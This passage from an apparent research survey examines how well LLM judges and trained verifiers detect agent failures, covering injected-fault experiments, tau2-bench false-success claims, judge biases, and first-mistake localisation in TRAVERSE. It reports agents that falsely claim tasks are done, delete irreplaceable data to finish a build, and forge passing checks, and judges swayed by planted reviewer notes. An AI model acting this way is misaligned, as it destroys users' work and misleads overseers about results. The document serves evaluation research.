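Such a judge need not have low recall. A judge that flags 40% of correct replies will also flag 40% of the faults that leave those replies unchanged, and these flags will look like detections in a report that gives only recall. The judge can also do better than chance over a mixed set of tasks. If agents skip the eligibility check mainly on expensive orders, a judge that flags expensive orders will flag a larger share of faulty runs than of correct ones. It has learned which orders are likely to have faults, but it would flag the same orders if the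 agent had done everything right.

A judge that sees the whole trajectory has similar limits. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that a text-only judge may be missing workspace files, database records, the state of an interface and live web content. These gaps can also make a judge reject good work. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes judges wrongly rejecting work when the agent had changed an internal setting or deleted a record but no screenshot showed it.

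### Injected faults at a support desk

To measure how much the view matters, Mohammadi built pairs of runs that differ in exactly one fault. A fixed script plays the agent. It verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy, checks eligibility, issues a refund or escalates the case, and replies. A second program makes one edit to the script's list of tool calls and replays the edited list in a fresh environment, so the tool results are genuine. The environment allows a refund without an eligibility check, as a real payment service would. The test set contains 100 clean runs and 50 runs with each of six faults.

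Paired discrimination is the share of faulty runs that a judge flags minus the share it flags of the clean runs they were made from. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't tell a faulty run from its clean original. The table gives recall, with paired discrimination in parentheses, for an eight-rule program and for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in both set-ups.

| Injected fault | Rules | Judge with request and reply | Judge that checks every step |
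|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the order again instead of reading the policy | 0% (0.00) | 34% (0.00) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Requested the policy for an invented product | 100% (+1.00) | 34% (0.00) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Refunded without the eligibility check | 100% (+1.00) | 74% (0.00) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Refunded more than the authorised amount | 100% (+1.00) | 76% (0.00) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Stopped before refunding or escalating | 100% (+1.00) | 100% (+0.66) | 96% (+0.96) |
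| Added an invented promise to the reply | 0% (0.00) | 50% (+0.16) | 18% (+0.18) |
| All faults | 67% (+0.60) | 61% (+0.16) | 86% (+0.83) |
| False alarms on clean runs | 0% | 33% | 0% |

The first four faults leave the reply unchanged, so the zeros in the middle column follow from the argument above. Readers could still mistake the recall beside them for detection. Even subtracting the overall false-alarm rate from the overall recall would be misleading, because it gives 28 points where the paired figure is 16. The difference arises largely because many faults are in refund cases, where the judge flagged 23 of 34 clean runs, compared with 10 of 66 in cases that called for escalation. Recall on the four faults was also unstable. It fell from 34–76% to 20–26% when Mohammadi reran the prompt in October with the same model input on a newer version of the serving software.

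Separating serious faults from harmless ones doesn't solve the problem. The judge with the narrow view flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong refund or a missing escalation and 45% of those that did not. After pairing, these figures fall to +0.39 and +0.05, and the remainder comes entirely from the early stops and the invented promises, which change the reply.

The judge that checked every step raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate extends to 3.6%. If 5% of runs were faulty, its precision would be 100% at the observed rate but only 55% at the upper end of the interval. The precision of the judge with the narrow view would be 9%.

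#### View and instruction

The two set-ups differ in what the model reads and in what it has to do, so the table alone can't show which difference matters. According to *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), studies of judge bias vary the judge rather than the evidence it receives. In October, Mohammadi combined each view with each instruction, and also judged the missing clean runs so that each of the 300 faults was paired with a clean run.

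When the model saw only the request and reply, telling it to check each step did not help, and paired discrimination on the four hidden faults stayed at zero. When it saw all the steps but was told to judge only the reply, discrimination was +0.69. It flagged all 100 refunds that were unchecked or too large, but only 32 of the 50 requests for an invented product and 6 of the 50 repeated lookups. When it saw all the steps and was told to check them, discrimination reached +1.00. The model therefore had to see the steps to detect any of the four faults, and the instruction to check them improved detection of the less serious ones.

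#### Promises and a smaller judge

A judge can miss invented promises even when it has all the evidence it needs to detect them. The procedure tells the agent to assert only what the tool results support, and the judge that checked every step had both the reply and all the results. In one run, the reply ended by saying that the agent had cancelled a subscription, although no tool result mentions one. The judge went through all six steps, found that the agent had followed the procedure, and reported that the run was correct with confidence 0.92.

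According to a keyword search, the judge discussed the reply in 39 of its 41 written justifications for missed promises, and in 11 it named the invented content and accepted it. The injector used four sentences. The judge flagged an apology with a €10 voucher in all 8 cases, but flagged the other three sentences in only 1 of 42 cases combined. The 18% recall therefore depends mostly on how often the voucher appeared in the sample. A separate prompt for comparing each sentence of the reply with the tool results might work better, but Mohammadi did not test one.

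With Llama 3.1 at 8 billion parameters, the same step-by-step prompt failed to separate faulty runs from clean ones. The model flagged 397 of 400 runs, including every clean one. Its recall was 99% and its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.85. Flagging every run would give about the same F1 score, because three-quarters of the runs were faulty. The model still often identified the faulty step, naming the one with the injected fault in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged. A test with one prompt can't show whether the model was too small or the instruction was unsuitable for it.

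All these figures come from one simulated support desk and two small models. The designer of a test like this also chooses how many faults don't show in the reply, here 200 of 300. In 60 further runs with Qwen2.5 as the agent, all 20 refund replies stated the amount refunded, so a wrong amount would probably have been visible. The zero for hidden faults holds for any judge that sees only the request and the reply, but the other numbers can't be applied to other agents.

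### False success in recorded runs

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tests judges on failures that agents produced on their own. It uses 9,876 public tau2-bench runs by eight model families, of which 1,730 ended in the wrong database state. A failed run counts as a false success if its last message contains a phrase such as "has been processed" or "all set" and no phrase such as "I cannot". False successes were 45% of failures in the airline domain, 47% in retail and 3% in telecom. Overall, they were 36% of failures, or about 6% of all runs.

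A person who read 200 of the failed runs agreed with 91.5% of the labels. A label means that the agent sounded finished in a run that failed. The agent's particular claim may still be true, because an agent that truthfully reports one change but has missed another can get the same label.

The rate of false successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In telecom, unlike the other two domains, the simulated customer can also check the state of the system, which may discourage false claims. But telecom is only one domain, with 15 false successes, and it differs from the others in other ways.

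#### Five judges and a word count

GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini each judged about 95 false successes and 105 genuine ones. Each judge was tested with several prompts, including ones that supplied the full transcript, left out the agent's last message, provided a checklist, showed tool records without the agent's prose, or asked the judge to go through the run turn by turn. Three of the judges also received the benchmark's own specification of the task, including the expected actions. The highest AUROC for any combination was 0.64, from Sonnet without the agent's last message. Most of these judges were a generation or more older than the agents, which included Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can do.

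A much simpler method did better. It counts words and word pairs in a run, gives less weight to those that occur in many runs, and feeds the counts to an ordinary classifier trained on labeled runs. On tasks absent from its training data, its AUROC was about 0.83. One check took about a millisecond on a processor, compared with about four seconds for a call to a judge. The classifier was trained on many labeled examples from the benchmark, while the judges were given none. The classifier also depends on the vocabulary of the domain. When it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, its AUROC was below 0.70, and one version needed 100 labeled examples of each class from the new domain to return to 0.83.

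The study also claims that the classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge for the same amount of human review. If people review 10% of the runs, the classifier's recall is 72% and the judge's is 13%. However, the reported recall and precision imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test set and about 45% of the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of all runs can find only 22% of the false successes. The AUROC figures don't depend on this share, so they give a fairer comparison.

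#### Confident last messages

The study attributes the judges' failure to the agents' confident last messages. Its main evidence is a comparison of false successes with honest failures, in which the agent admits that it couldn't complete the task or hands it over. GPT-4o, Sonnet and Llama gave honest failures suspicion scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher than false successes, so the judges evidently relied on the agent's own account. Both groups are failed runs, though, so the comparison shows which failures are easier to recognise. It doesn't establish the study's claim that the judges' verdicts run against the truth.

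Confident messages were not the whole problem, since removing the last message raised the AUROC of four of the five judges by at most 0.08 and lowered that of DeepSeek-R1. Missing information also seems to have played a part. The study concludes that the judges had enough information and failed to use it, because Sonnet scored 0.632 with the task specification and 0.640 without the last message. But the prompt with the specification kept the last message. Sonnet scored 0.576 on the matching prompt without the specification, so the specification did help it. The specification also raised GPT-4o's score from 0.488 to 0.529 but made no difference to Llama's.

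A second experiment in the study, on the personal-app benchmark AppWorld, is weaker evidence. Three judges read lists of API calls from 100 false successes and 100 honest failures, and the best AUROC was 0.54. The test set contained no successful runs, so a judge that correctly answered "not completed" all 200 times with the same confidence would have an AUROC of 0.5. The experiment therefore can't show whether a judge recognises failure.

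### Where the two studies agree

The support-desk judge found 86% of faults without a false alarm, while the five tau2-bench judges did little better than guessing, partly because the tasks differed. The support-desk judge had eight numbered rules, and each injected fault broke one of them in a short run that otherwise followed a fixed script. The tau2-bench judges had to decide whether a long conversation had led to the right database entries. Their system prompt also allowed them to write only a verdict and a confidence, whereas the support-desk judge wrote out its reasoning first. That restriction can't fully explain the gap, because DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini reason before they answer and did no better.

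The results are much closer for unsupported claims in the final reply, the faults that most resemble false success. The support-desk judge missed 82% of the invented promises. It also did worse on the 60 runs in which a model played the agent. The rule checker and the outcome check found faults in 13 of these runs, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. In the October rerun, the judge given all the steps flagged only 6 of the 13, compared with 44 of the 50 injected early stops. The 7 it missed all ended after the order lookup, with a reply that reads like a resolution. It also flagged 4 of the 47 runs that the checks had passed. The sample is small and the same model was both agent and judge, but the results suggest that injected faults can make a judge look better than it will be in use.

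### Judges that query the environment

A judge that can look up the order in the database doesn't have to rely on the agent's reply. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps, using 155 tasks and 516 trajectories that cover web search, files, Postgres databases and office documents. For all but the search tasks, the benchmark re-executes the recorded actions to restore the environment to its final state, which the judge can then inspect with tools. For search tasks, the judge can search the web.

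With tools, the average F1 score rose from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5-mini at low reasoning effort and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The gains varied by task. For GPT-5-mini, tools added 31 points on presentations but less than 2 on Postgres. A likely reason is that a database trajectory already contains many query results, whereas a list of clicks shows little of how a slide looks.

Shi and colleagues' results don't fully support their claim that their tool-using judges consistently beat the best text-only ones. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, more than GPT-5-mini with them. The absolute scores should also be compared with a baseline. A judge that accepts every run has an F1 of 66.7 if half the runs are successful, and several text-only scores on the databases were no higher.

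Allowing more rounds of tool use raised the scores, with the largest gains at small budgets. More reasoning did not always help. GPT-5-mini scored 72.4 with low reasoning effort, 76.0 with medium and 73.8 with high. Outside a benchmark, a developer can't restore the final state by repeating the agent's actions if one of them was a payment. The judge would need a snapshot of that state or read access to the live system soon after the run.

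### Biases in the verdict

Even with the right evidence, a judge may be influenced by features unrelated to the quality of the work. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tests nine such biases, including preferences for answers in a certain position, longer answers and statements by authority figures. *BabelJudge* (2026) adds biases specific to agents. A judge comparing two trajectories may prefer the longer one, or overlook that one calls a tool that doesn't exist or passes wrong values to a real one.

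Judge models can be biased in opposite directions. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five models preferred answers padded with filler, Claude preferred the shorter version, and GPT-4o was almost neutral. A correction that penalises length would therefore make Claude's verdicts worse.

#### A note from an earlier reviewer

In practice, a judge's prompt often contains the result of an earlier check. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested what happens when that result is wrong. Their four judges had the full trajectory and tools to inspect the environment. Each judge first assessed a run three times, and the majority counted as its verdict. It then assessed the run three more times with a note saying that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite conclusion. The note overturned up to 40% of the initially correct verdicts, depending on the judge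 and dataset.

In one example, a judge queried a database, confirmed that all 200 rows had been migrated, and passed the run with a score of 0.99. When given the note, it confirmed the same 200 rows but deferred to the expert and failed the run. A panel of three models classified the changed verdicts by comparing each run of the judge with and without the note. In 67% and 75% of the harmful changes for the two Claude judges, the judge stated the right conclusion and then reversed it, as in the example. The open-weight judges more often stopped searching early or invented evidence.

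A note that asserted a fault had a much larger effect than one that asked the judge to check for it, and "definitely" had more effect than "might". Even a remark from someone who admitted they had only skimmed the run changed about a tenth of the correct verdicts. On four of the five datasets, the judges were easier to persuade that good work had failed than that failed work was good. The Claude judges changed their verdicts more often on runs they investigated for longer. Difficult runs probably take longer to investigate and leave more room for doubt, so this pattern doesn't show that investigation makes a judge more suggestible.

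When the judge's first verdict was wrong, the note was true and often helped. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the main judge, the note overturned 18% of correct verdicts and 30% of wrong ones, so the evidence still had some influence. Adding one sentence warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable reduced these figures to 5% and 12%. Brown and colleagues stress that such remedies remove more help than harm, which is true in percentage points (18 against 13). Proportionally, however, the warning removed more of the harmful changes (72%) than of the helpful ones (60%). Brown and colleagues wrote the warning knowing what kind of note to expect, so it may work less well against other kinds. A developer who can leave earlier verdicts out of the prompt avoids the problem but loses the corrections.

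#### Preference for a model's own work

Several studies report that judges favour their own answers. To separate bias from skill, researchers usually look at cases where the judge's own answer was worse and count how often the judge still votes for it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) object that the judge also finds these questions hard, so it may vote for a wrong answer no matter who wrote it. As a control, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how often the judge voted for that one. They count only the difference between the two rates as self-preference.

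In reproductions of four earlier studies, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured effect, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers an average of 37.6% of its vote, only 4.9 points more than it gave to inferior answers by others. The difference rose to 9.2 points for the model in the same family with 14 billion parameters and 11.9 for the one with 32 billion. The bias is therefore smaller than earlier figures suggested, but it may not disappear as models improve.

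Studies disagree on how much hiding the author's name reduces a judge's bias toward its own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which used medical questions, every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did, and hiding the names removed only about 8% of the bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found no self-preference when judges didn't know the author. But labels raised the scores of work marked as the judge's own and lowered the scores of work marked as another's, whether or not the labels were true.

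The difference probably arises because judges in the medical study read complete answers, whose style can reveal a familiar author even without a name, while those in the study by Chae and colleagues scored selections, which carry little style. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges favoured their own outputs more strongly when they recognised them, which fits this explanation. Switching to another judge from the same model family may not remove this bias, because earlier work cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges also prefer the outputs of related models.

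Most of this evidence concerns single answers, not agents' trajectories. Brown and colleagues provide one piece of tentative evidence from agents. On the two datasets where Sonnet 4.6 had produced the runs, false notes changed fewer of Sonnet's correct verdicts than of Opus 4.7's. Self-preference could explain why notes that called Sonnet's successful runs failures had less effect on its verdicts, but it should have given notes that called its failed runs successes more effect.

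## Finding the step where a run went wrong

Most of the judges discussed so far gave one verdict on a whole run. A developer who wants to fix an agent, or restart a failed run from a point before the error, also needs to know which step went wrong. That step can come long before the run ends. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed runs in which people had marked the step that caused the failure. A median of 48 steps followed it.

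### What counts as the first mistake

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, count a step as a mistake if the agent commits to a thought or action rather than merely reading something, the thought or action is wrong given the evidence the agent had at that point, and it leads the task away from a solution. The first mistake is the earliest such step. A tool's reply is never a mistake, because the agent did not write it.

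Suppose the airline agent from the earlier example has to move a booking to 7 March. It enters the date as 07/03 in an update tool that reads the month first, so the booking moves to 3 July. The tool's reply shows the July date, but the agent tells the customer that everything is done. If the tool's description specifies the date format, the first mistake is the update, and the false message is an error that follows from it. If the description doesn't mention the format, the agent had no reason to doubt its entry. The first mistake is then the message, because the agent sent it after the tool's reply had shown the July date.

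Some failures have no first mistake in this sense. An agent may make a series of weak but defensible choices and run out of steps before it finishes. Rahman and colleagues call these failures diffuse.

*CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) searches in the opposite direction, tracing the error back from the failing test through earlier decisions to the one that started the chain. The two rules can pick different steps. If an agent makes a mistake, repairs it and later makes an unrelated mistake that causes the run to fail, the first rule picks the early mistake and the second picks the later one.

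### Earlier benchmarks and injected errors

Two benchmarks from 2025, TRAIL and Who&When, are dedicated to this kind of search. In TRAIL, the task is to locate errors in agent traces. In Who&When, it is to identify which agent in a system of several cooperating agents caused a failure, and at which step. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, explain that this is difficult because an invented fact or a misrouted message can pass through several rounds of interaction, and its origin is hard to see from the resulting failures.

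Labeling such runs by hand takes a lot of work. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided most of it by injecting errors at known steps. They took sound runs from an existing collection, changed one step in each, and had a language model write the rest of the run to fit the error. The changes introduced faulty reasoning, a wrong tool call or a pointless detour, or made the agent carry on when the task was impossible or already finished. Half of the 63,484 runs in the dataset contain an error. When people checked a sample of 500 runs, they agreed with the marked step 94.5% of the time.

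Liu and colleagues then trained a model with 4 billion parameters to name the faulty step and describe the error. It got both right in 53.75% of cases, while four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters without this training got at most 9.07%. The researchers required a description because, in preliminary tests, models had reached about 71.5% on the step number alone, often by guessing. Their program compares descriptions by matching characters, not meaning, so a model without the training may lose credit for describing the right error in unfamiliar words. The comparison also includes no large model, so it doesn't support their conclusion that general-purpose models fail at this task regardless of size.

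A second experiment suggests that training on similar tasks matters more for finding the step where an error occurred than for detecting that there was one. Liu and colleagues trained a version of the model without any tasks in simulated physical environments, then tested it on those tasks. Its F1 score for detection was 83.1%, compared with 83.8% for the model trained on all domains. Its score for locating and describing the error was 38.25%, compared with the other model's 52.54%.

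### How people labeled the runs in TRAVERSE

Rahman and colleagues studied mistakes that agents made on their own. They analysed 2,518 runs: 1,851 on TerminalBench, where agents work in a Linux terminal; 565 on SWE-bench and its variants; and 102 on BixBench, a set of data-analysis tasks in biology. The TerminalBench and SWE-bench runs came from existing collections, including TRAIL and *CodeTracer*. The agents in those runs used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, so the rates below may not hold for newer models. Rahman and colleagues selected 1,423 of the 2,518 runs, with 44,341 steps in total, for a benchmark called TRAVERSE.

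Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run. A third settled disagreements, and the team discarded the few runs that remained unresolved. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.77 for whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 for which step contained the first one. For the science runs, the annotators' screen showed suggestions from language models. The team told annotators to check each step independently, but the suggestions could still have biased their labels towards the answers that models tend to give.

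The preprint contains unfinished passages. It refers to "Appendix ??", has bracketed placeholders where results should be, and describes selecting 600 SWE-bench runs from a corpus that has only 565.

A labeled mistake differs from a failed task, as the following counts show. Rahman and colleagues report 343 and 588, and the other two counts are calculated from their totals.

| | Solved the task | Failed the task |
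|---|---|---|
| Run with a labeled first mistake | 343 | 783 |
| Run with no labeled mistake | 804 | 588 |

About 43% of the failed runs therefore have no step that a method for locating first mistakes could find.

### What agents did after the first mistake

Agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake. The rate was 72% in software engineering and 19% in computer use. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. In software engineering, tests expose errors and confirm repairs, whereas terminal tasks often provide neither kind of feedback.

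Language models read the agents' later reasoning and found no acknowledgement of the mistake in 38.5% of runs. Agents that did acknowledge it recovered about as often as those that did not. In software engineering, both groups recovered 76% of the time, and in computer use the rates were 18% and 16%. Warning an agent about a mistake may therefore achieve little unless the agent also has a way to find and test a repair.

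The most common type of error is usually not the type that starts a failure. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45% of all 6,967 errors but only 24% of first errors. Reasoning and planning errors made up 35% of all errors and 46% of first errors. A developer who counts errors by type could therefore focus mostly on errors that follow from earlier ones. A language model assigned these types, and its agreement with a second model was moderate, with a kappa of 0.66 for the ten broad families of error and 0.30 for the detailed categories.

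Errors also tend to follow other errors. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, these figures rose to 40.4% and 58.1%. Rahman and colleagues interpret the rise as one error causing the next, but the comparison pools runs without any mistakes and runs with many. Wrong steps come disproportionately from runs with many mistakes, so errors would be more common after a wrong step even if no mistake caused another. The figures therefore overstate how much one error leads to others.

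The paper reports that 84.1% of failed runs in software engineering and computer use ended on a step labeled correct (one caption gives 83.5%). It calls these failures silent because the last step shows no sign of what went wrong. But this share includes failed runs with no labeled mistake, which end on a correct step by definition. Among failed runs with a labeled mistake, the share is a little over 70%, calculated from the same figures. A correct last step also need not look like success, since an agent that honestly reports that it couldn't finish has made no mistake in that step. Still, the figure shows that checking only the last step would miss most failures.

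### Unsafe actions in runs that passed

Rahman and colleagues also searched all the runs for unsafe actions. They used a keyword scan to find candidates, then gave a language-model judge the full trajectory to decide whether each action was unsafe, whether the task required it and whether it was reversible. The main judge flagged 65 actions. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent did not acknowledge any risk. The most common were overwriting files (19), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13).

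In one run, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project. It deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and then completed the build. The benchmark scored the task as solved. In other runs, agents faked their results, for example by writing placeholder solutions or forging a passing check.

The annotators had labeled 54% of the unsafe actions as correct steps. They defined mistakes in terms of progress towards the goal, so deleting a directory to free disk space could count as correct. A verifier trained on such labels may learn to accept destructive steps. Unsafe actions therefore need to be defined and labeled separately.

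Such cases were rare. Between 3 and 14 solved runs (roughly 0.3% to 1.2% of all solved runs) contained an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which of two language models classified them. The wide range shows that the count is uncertain, but even the lower rate would matter to a company that lets agents work on its live systems.

### Six frontier judges on TRAVERSE

Rahman and colleagues gave six large models the task and the full trajectory, and asked each for the number of the first faulty step, or −1 if there was none. The table shows how often each model identified the exact step in runs with a mistake, and how well it distinguished runs with a mistake from runs without one. The false-alarm rates and the last row are calculated from the published precision, recall and run counts. "SWE" stands for SWE-bench and "Term." for TerminalBench.

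| Judge | Exact step, SWE | Exact step, Term. | Detection F1, SWE | Detection F1, Term. | False alarms, SWE | False alarms, Term. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 65.1% | 88.1% | 48% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 32.2% | 63.7% | 87.8% | 34% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 42.8% | 88.2% | 17% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 69.9% | 87.2% | 55% | 80% |
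| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 27.7% | 64.9% | 85.2% | 39% | 72% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 65.0% | 82.4% | 55% | 62% |
| Flagging every run | – | – | 67.5% | 85.7% | 100% | 100% |

No judge found the exact step in more than 26.8% of the SWE-bench runs or 32.3% of the TerminalBench runs, but they often came close. GPT-5.5 was within three steps of the right one in 48.7% of the SWE-bench runs. That could save a person a lot of reading, but it is too imprecise for an automatic restart.

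A judge can score badly on this measure because it names the wrong step or because it reports no mistake at all. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 7.2%, mostly because it flagged only 32% of the SWE-bench runs that contained a mistake. When it flagged one of these runs, it named the right step about 23% of the time (7.2 divided by 32), not far below GPT-5.5's 27%.

The wording of the prompt may have contributed to this reluctance. Rahman and colleagues told the judges that an error must contribute directly to a wrong outcome or prevent a correct solution. But their annotators could mark a mistake in a run that later succeeded, and most of the software-engineering runs with a mistake did succeed. A judge that followed the prompt literally might report no error in such a run, which the benchmark would count as a miss.

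Other studies also find the task hard. On the long runs in *LongRCA Bench*, the best of five methods found the exact step in 13.2% of cases. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports that its own method averaged 34.11% over seven datasets, the highest of the methods tested. Rahman and colleagues also claim that accuracy falls as runs get longer, even within one domain, but their paper has a placeholder where the supporting figure should be.

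How a developer presents the trajectory also matters. Li, Yao and colleagues convert a run into a tree, in which steps that only inspect files stay under the current state and each step that changes something opens a new state. A model then searches the tree for the steps relevant to the failure. With GPT-5, this raised the F1 score for finding faulty steps from 18.8% to 48.0% and cut the average number of tokens from 58,500 to 31,100. These scores cover all faulty steps, not just the first, so they are not comparable with the exact-match rates above. But they suggest that results from one plain prompt understate what the same models can do when the trajectory is better prepared.

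### Whether detection is much easier

Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting a failure is far easier than locating it, based on F1 scores of up to 69.9% and 88.2% for detection and exact-match rates of at most about a third for location. But a judge can get a high F1 score by flagging almost every run, as the smaller support-desk judge did. In TRAVERSE, 306 of the 600 SWE-bench runs and 541 of the 721 TerminalBench runs contain a mistake, so flagging every run would give F1 scores of about 67.5% and 85.7%. The best judges score only about 2.5 points higher. Guessing the exact step in a 30-step run would rarely succeed, so the two measures have very different baselines.

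The judges do better than the F1 scores suggest, because each flags runs with a mistake more often than runs without one. On TerminalBench, Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 92% of runs with a mistake and about 51% of runs without one, a difference of 41 points. GPT-5.5 flagged 98% and about 80%, a difference of 18 points, although its F1 score is only one point lower. A team that let GPT-5.5 stop the runs it flagged would also stop most of the runs without a mistake. On BixBench, where flagging every run would give an F1 score of 54.3%, the best judge reached 80.0%, so detection clearly worked there. However, the runs in that set are much shorter, and there are only 102 of them.

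Some of the false alarms may be for runs that did fail, because TRAVERSE treats a run as correct if it has no labeled mistake, even if the agent failed the task. Going by the reported percentages, 14 of the 64 "correct" science runs failed. In the full corpus, about half of the terminal runs without a labeled mistake failed. Rahman and colleagues do not make clear how many of these are among the 180 "correct" terminal runs in the benchmark. If many are, a judge that correctly recognised them as failures would get a worse score.

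### Training a small verifier

Rahman and colleagues also trained their own verifier, Scout, from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. They had labels for each step but no explanations, so they gave Gemini 3 Flash the trajectories and labels and asked it to explain why each step was right or wrong. They kept an explanation only if its verdicts matched the labels. They first trained Scout to reproduce these explanations, using 1,904 trajectories from software engineering and computer use.

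In a second stage, Scout wrote four analyses of each trajectory, and a program compared their verdicts with the labels. The training method, GRPO, makes an analysis more likely if it scores above its group's average and less likely if it scores below. The score therefore has to be higher for a partly useful analysis than for a useless one.

For a run with mistakes, the main part of the score is the product of two recalls: the share of correct steps that Scout labels correct and the share of wrong steps that it labels wrong. Suppose a run has 27 correct steps and 3 wrong ones. An analysis that labels every step correct has recalls of 1 and 0. A second analysis finds one of the three mistakes but also flags nine correct steps, so its recalls are 2/3 and 1/3. Both pairs average 0.5, so a score based on the average would rate the two analyses equally. The products are 0 and 0.22, so the second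 analysis scores higher. Labeling every step wrong also gives a product of 0.

The product has a weight of 0.7, and a correct overall verdict on the run adds 0.3. When none of the four analyses has found a real mistake, the verdict part still rewards those that recognised that the run contained one. In a run without mistakes, an analysis gets the full score if it labels every step as correct and nothing if it flags any step as a mistake.

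Rahman and colleagues state that Scout locates the first mistake in a run better than much larger models do, and they set aside 258 runs to test this. But their results section gives scores only for best-of-N selection, in which Scout estimated the probability that each candidate run for a task was correct, and the run with the highest estimate became the agent's answer.

| | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
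|---|---|---|
| Selection by Scout | 90.2% | 78.0% |
| Selection by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Selection by Gemini 3 Flash | 80.9% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, one run | 81.8% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.4, one run | 81.8% | 76.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, one run | 67.4% | 76.8% |

The gain on Terminal-Bench is large, although 90.2% doesn't correspond to a whole number of its 89 tasks and Rahman and colleagues don't explain why. On SWE-bench, they describe an increase from 75.6% to 78.0%, but 75.6% is the lowest of the three single-agent results. The gain over the best one, 76.8%, is 1.2 points, or six tasks out of 500.

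An untrained verifier may do just as well. Rahman and colleagues took the candidate runs for these two benchmarks from work that Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) first published as a blog post. In a later paper, *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), the same group used Gemini 2.5 Flash without further training to choose among three runs for each SWE-bench Verified task. They scored each run by averaging all possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using only the most likely score. The chosen runs solved 78.2% of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues' pool also has about three runs per task, but the two pools may not be identical.

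Scout's training tasks probably overlap with the tasks in the selection test. Its software-engineering training runs came from several versions of SWE-bench, including SWE-bench Verified. The test uses all 500 Verified tasks, so any Verified run in the training data comes from a task in the test. The terminal tasks may overlap as well. Rahman and colleagues kept the 258 runs for the localisation test apart from the training runs, but they don't describe keeping the selection test's tasks out of training. A verifier trained on labelled attempts at a task may recognise the right solution without being any better at finding mistakes elsewhere.

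BixBench is a fairer test because Scout's training included no science runs. On that benchmark, selecting among 16 candidates raised the success rate from 50.1% to 53.2%.

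## Agreement between samples and stated confidence

The checks described so far compare a run with a schema, a required database state, a policy, or runs that people have labeled. A developer who has none of these can still run a model several times and see whether the results agree, or ask it how confident it is. Both methods can miss errors, because a model can repeat the same wrong answer or state high confidence in it.

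### Entropy over meanings

SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) checks a model's answer by having the model answer the same question several more times with different random seeds. It compares each sentence of the first answer with the other answers and treats the sentence as suspect if they don't support it. The method relies on the tendency of models to repeat facts they have learned well and to vary details they make up.

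Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented as a detector of invented answers in *Nature* in 2024, gives one score for a whole set of answers. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. In the simplest version, p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the answers that fall into each group, and the entropy is

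H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

Suppose a developer asks a model ten times what an airline charges for rebooking a ticket after 24 hours. The model answers $50 seven times, $75 twice and "no charge" once. The three groups contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, so the entropy is about 0.80 nats. Ten different answers would give the maximum of 2.30. The entropy is calculated for the question as a whole, so it is the same whichever answer a customer receives. A customer who got the "no charge" answer would also need to know that only one of the ten samples gave it.

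If all ten answers give the fee as $75 when it is $50, the entropy is zero even though the answer is false, and more samples won't reveal the error. Ten samples can also make an answer look more stable than it is. A model that gives a different answer 10% of the time will still give the same answer ten times in a row in about 35% of cases.

### From single answers to whole runs

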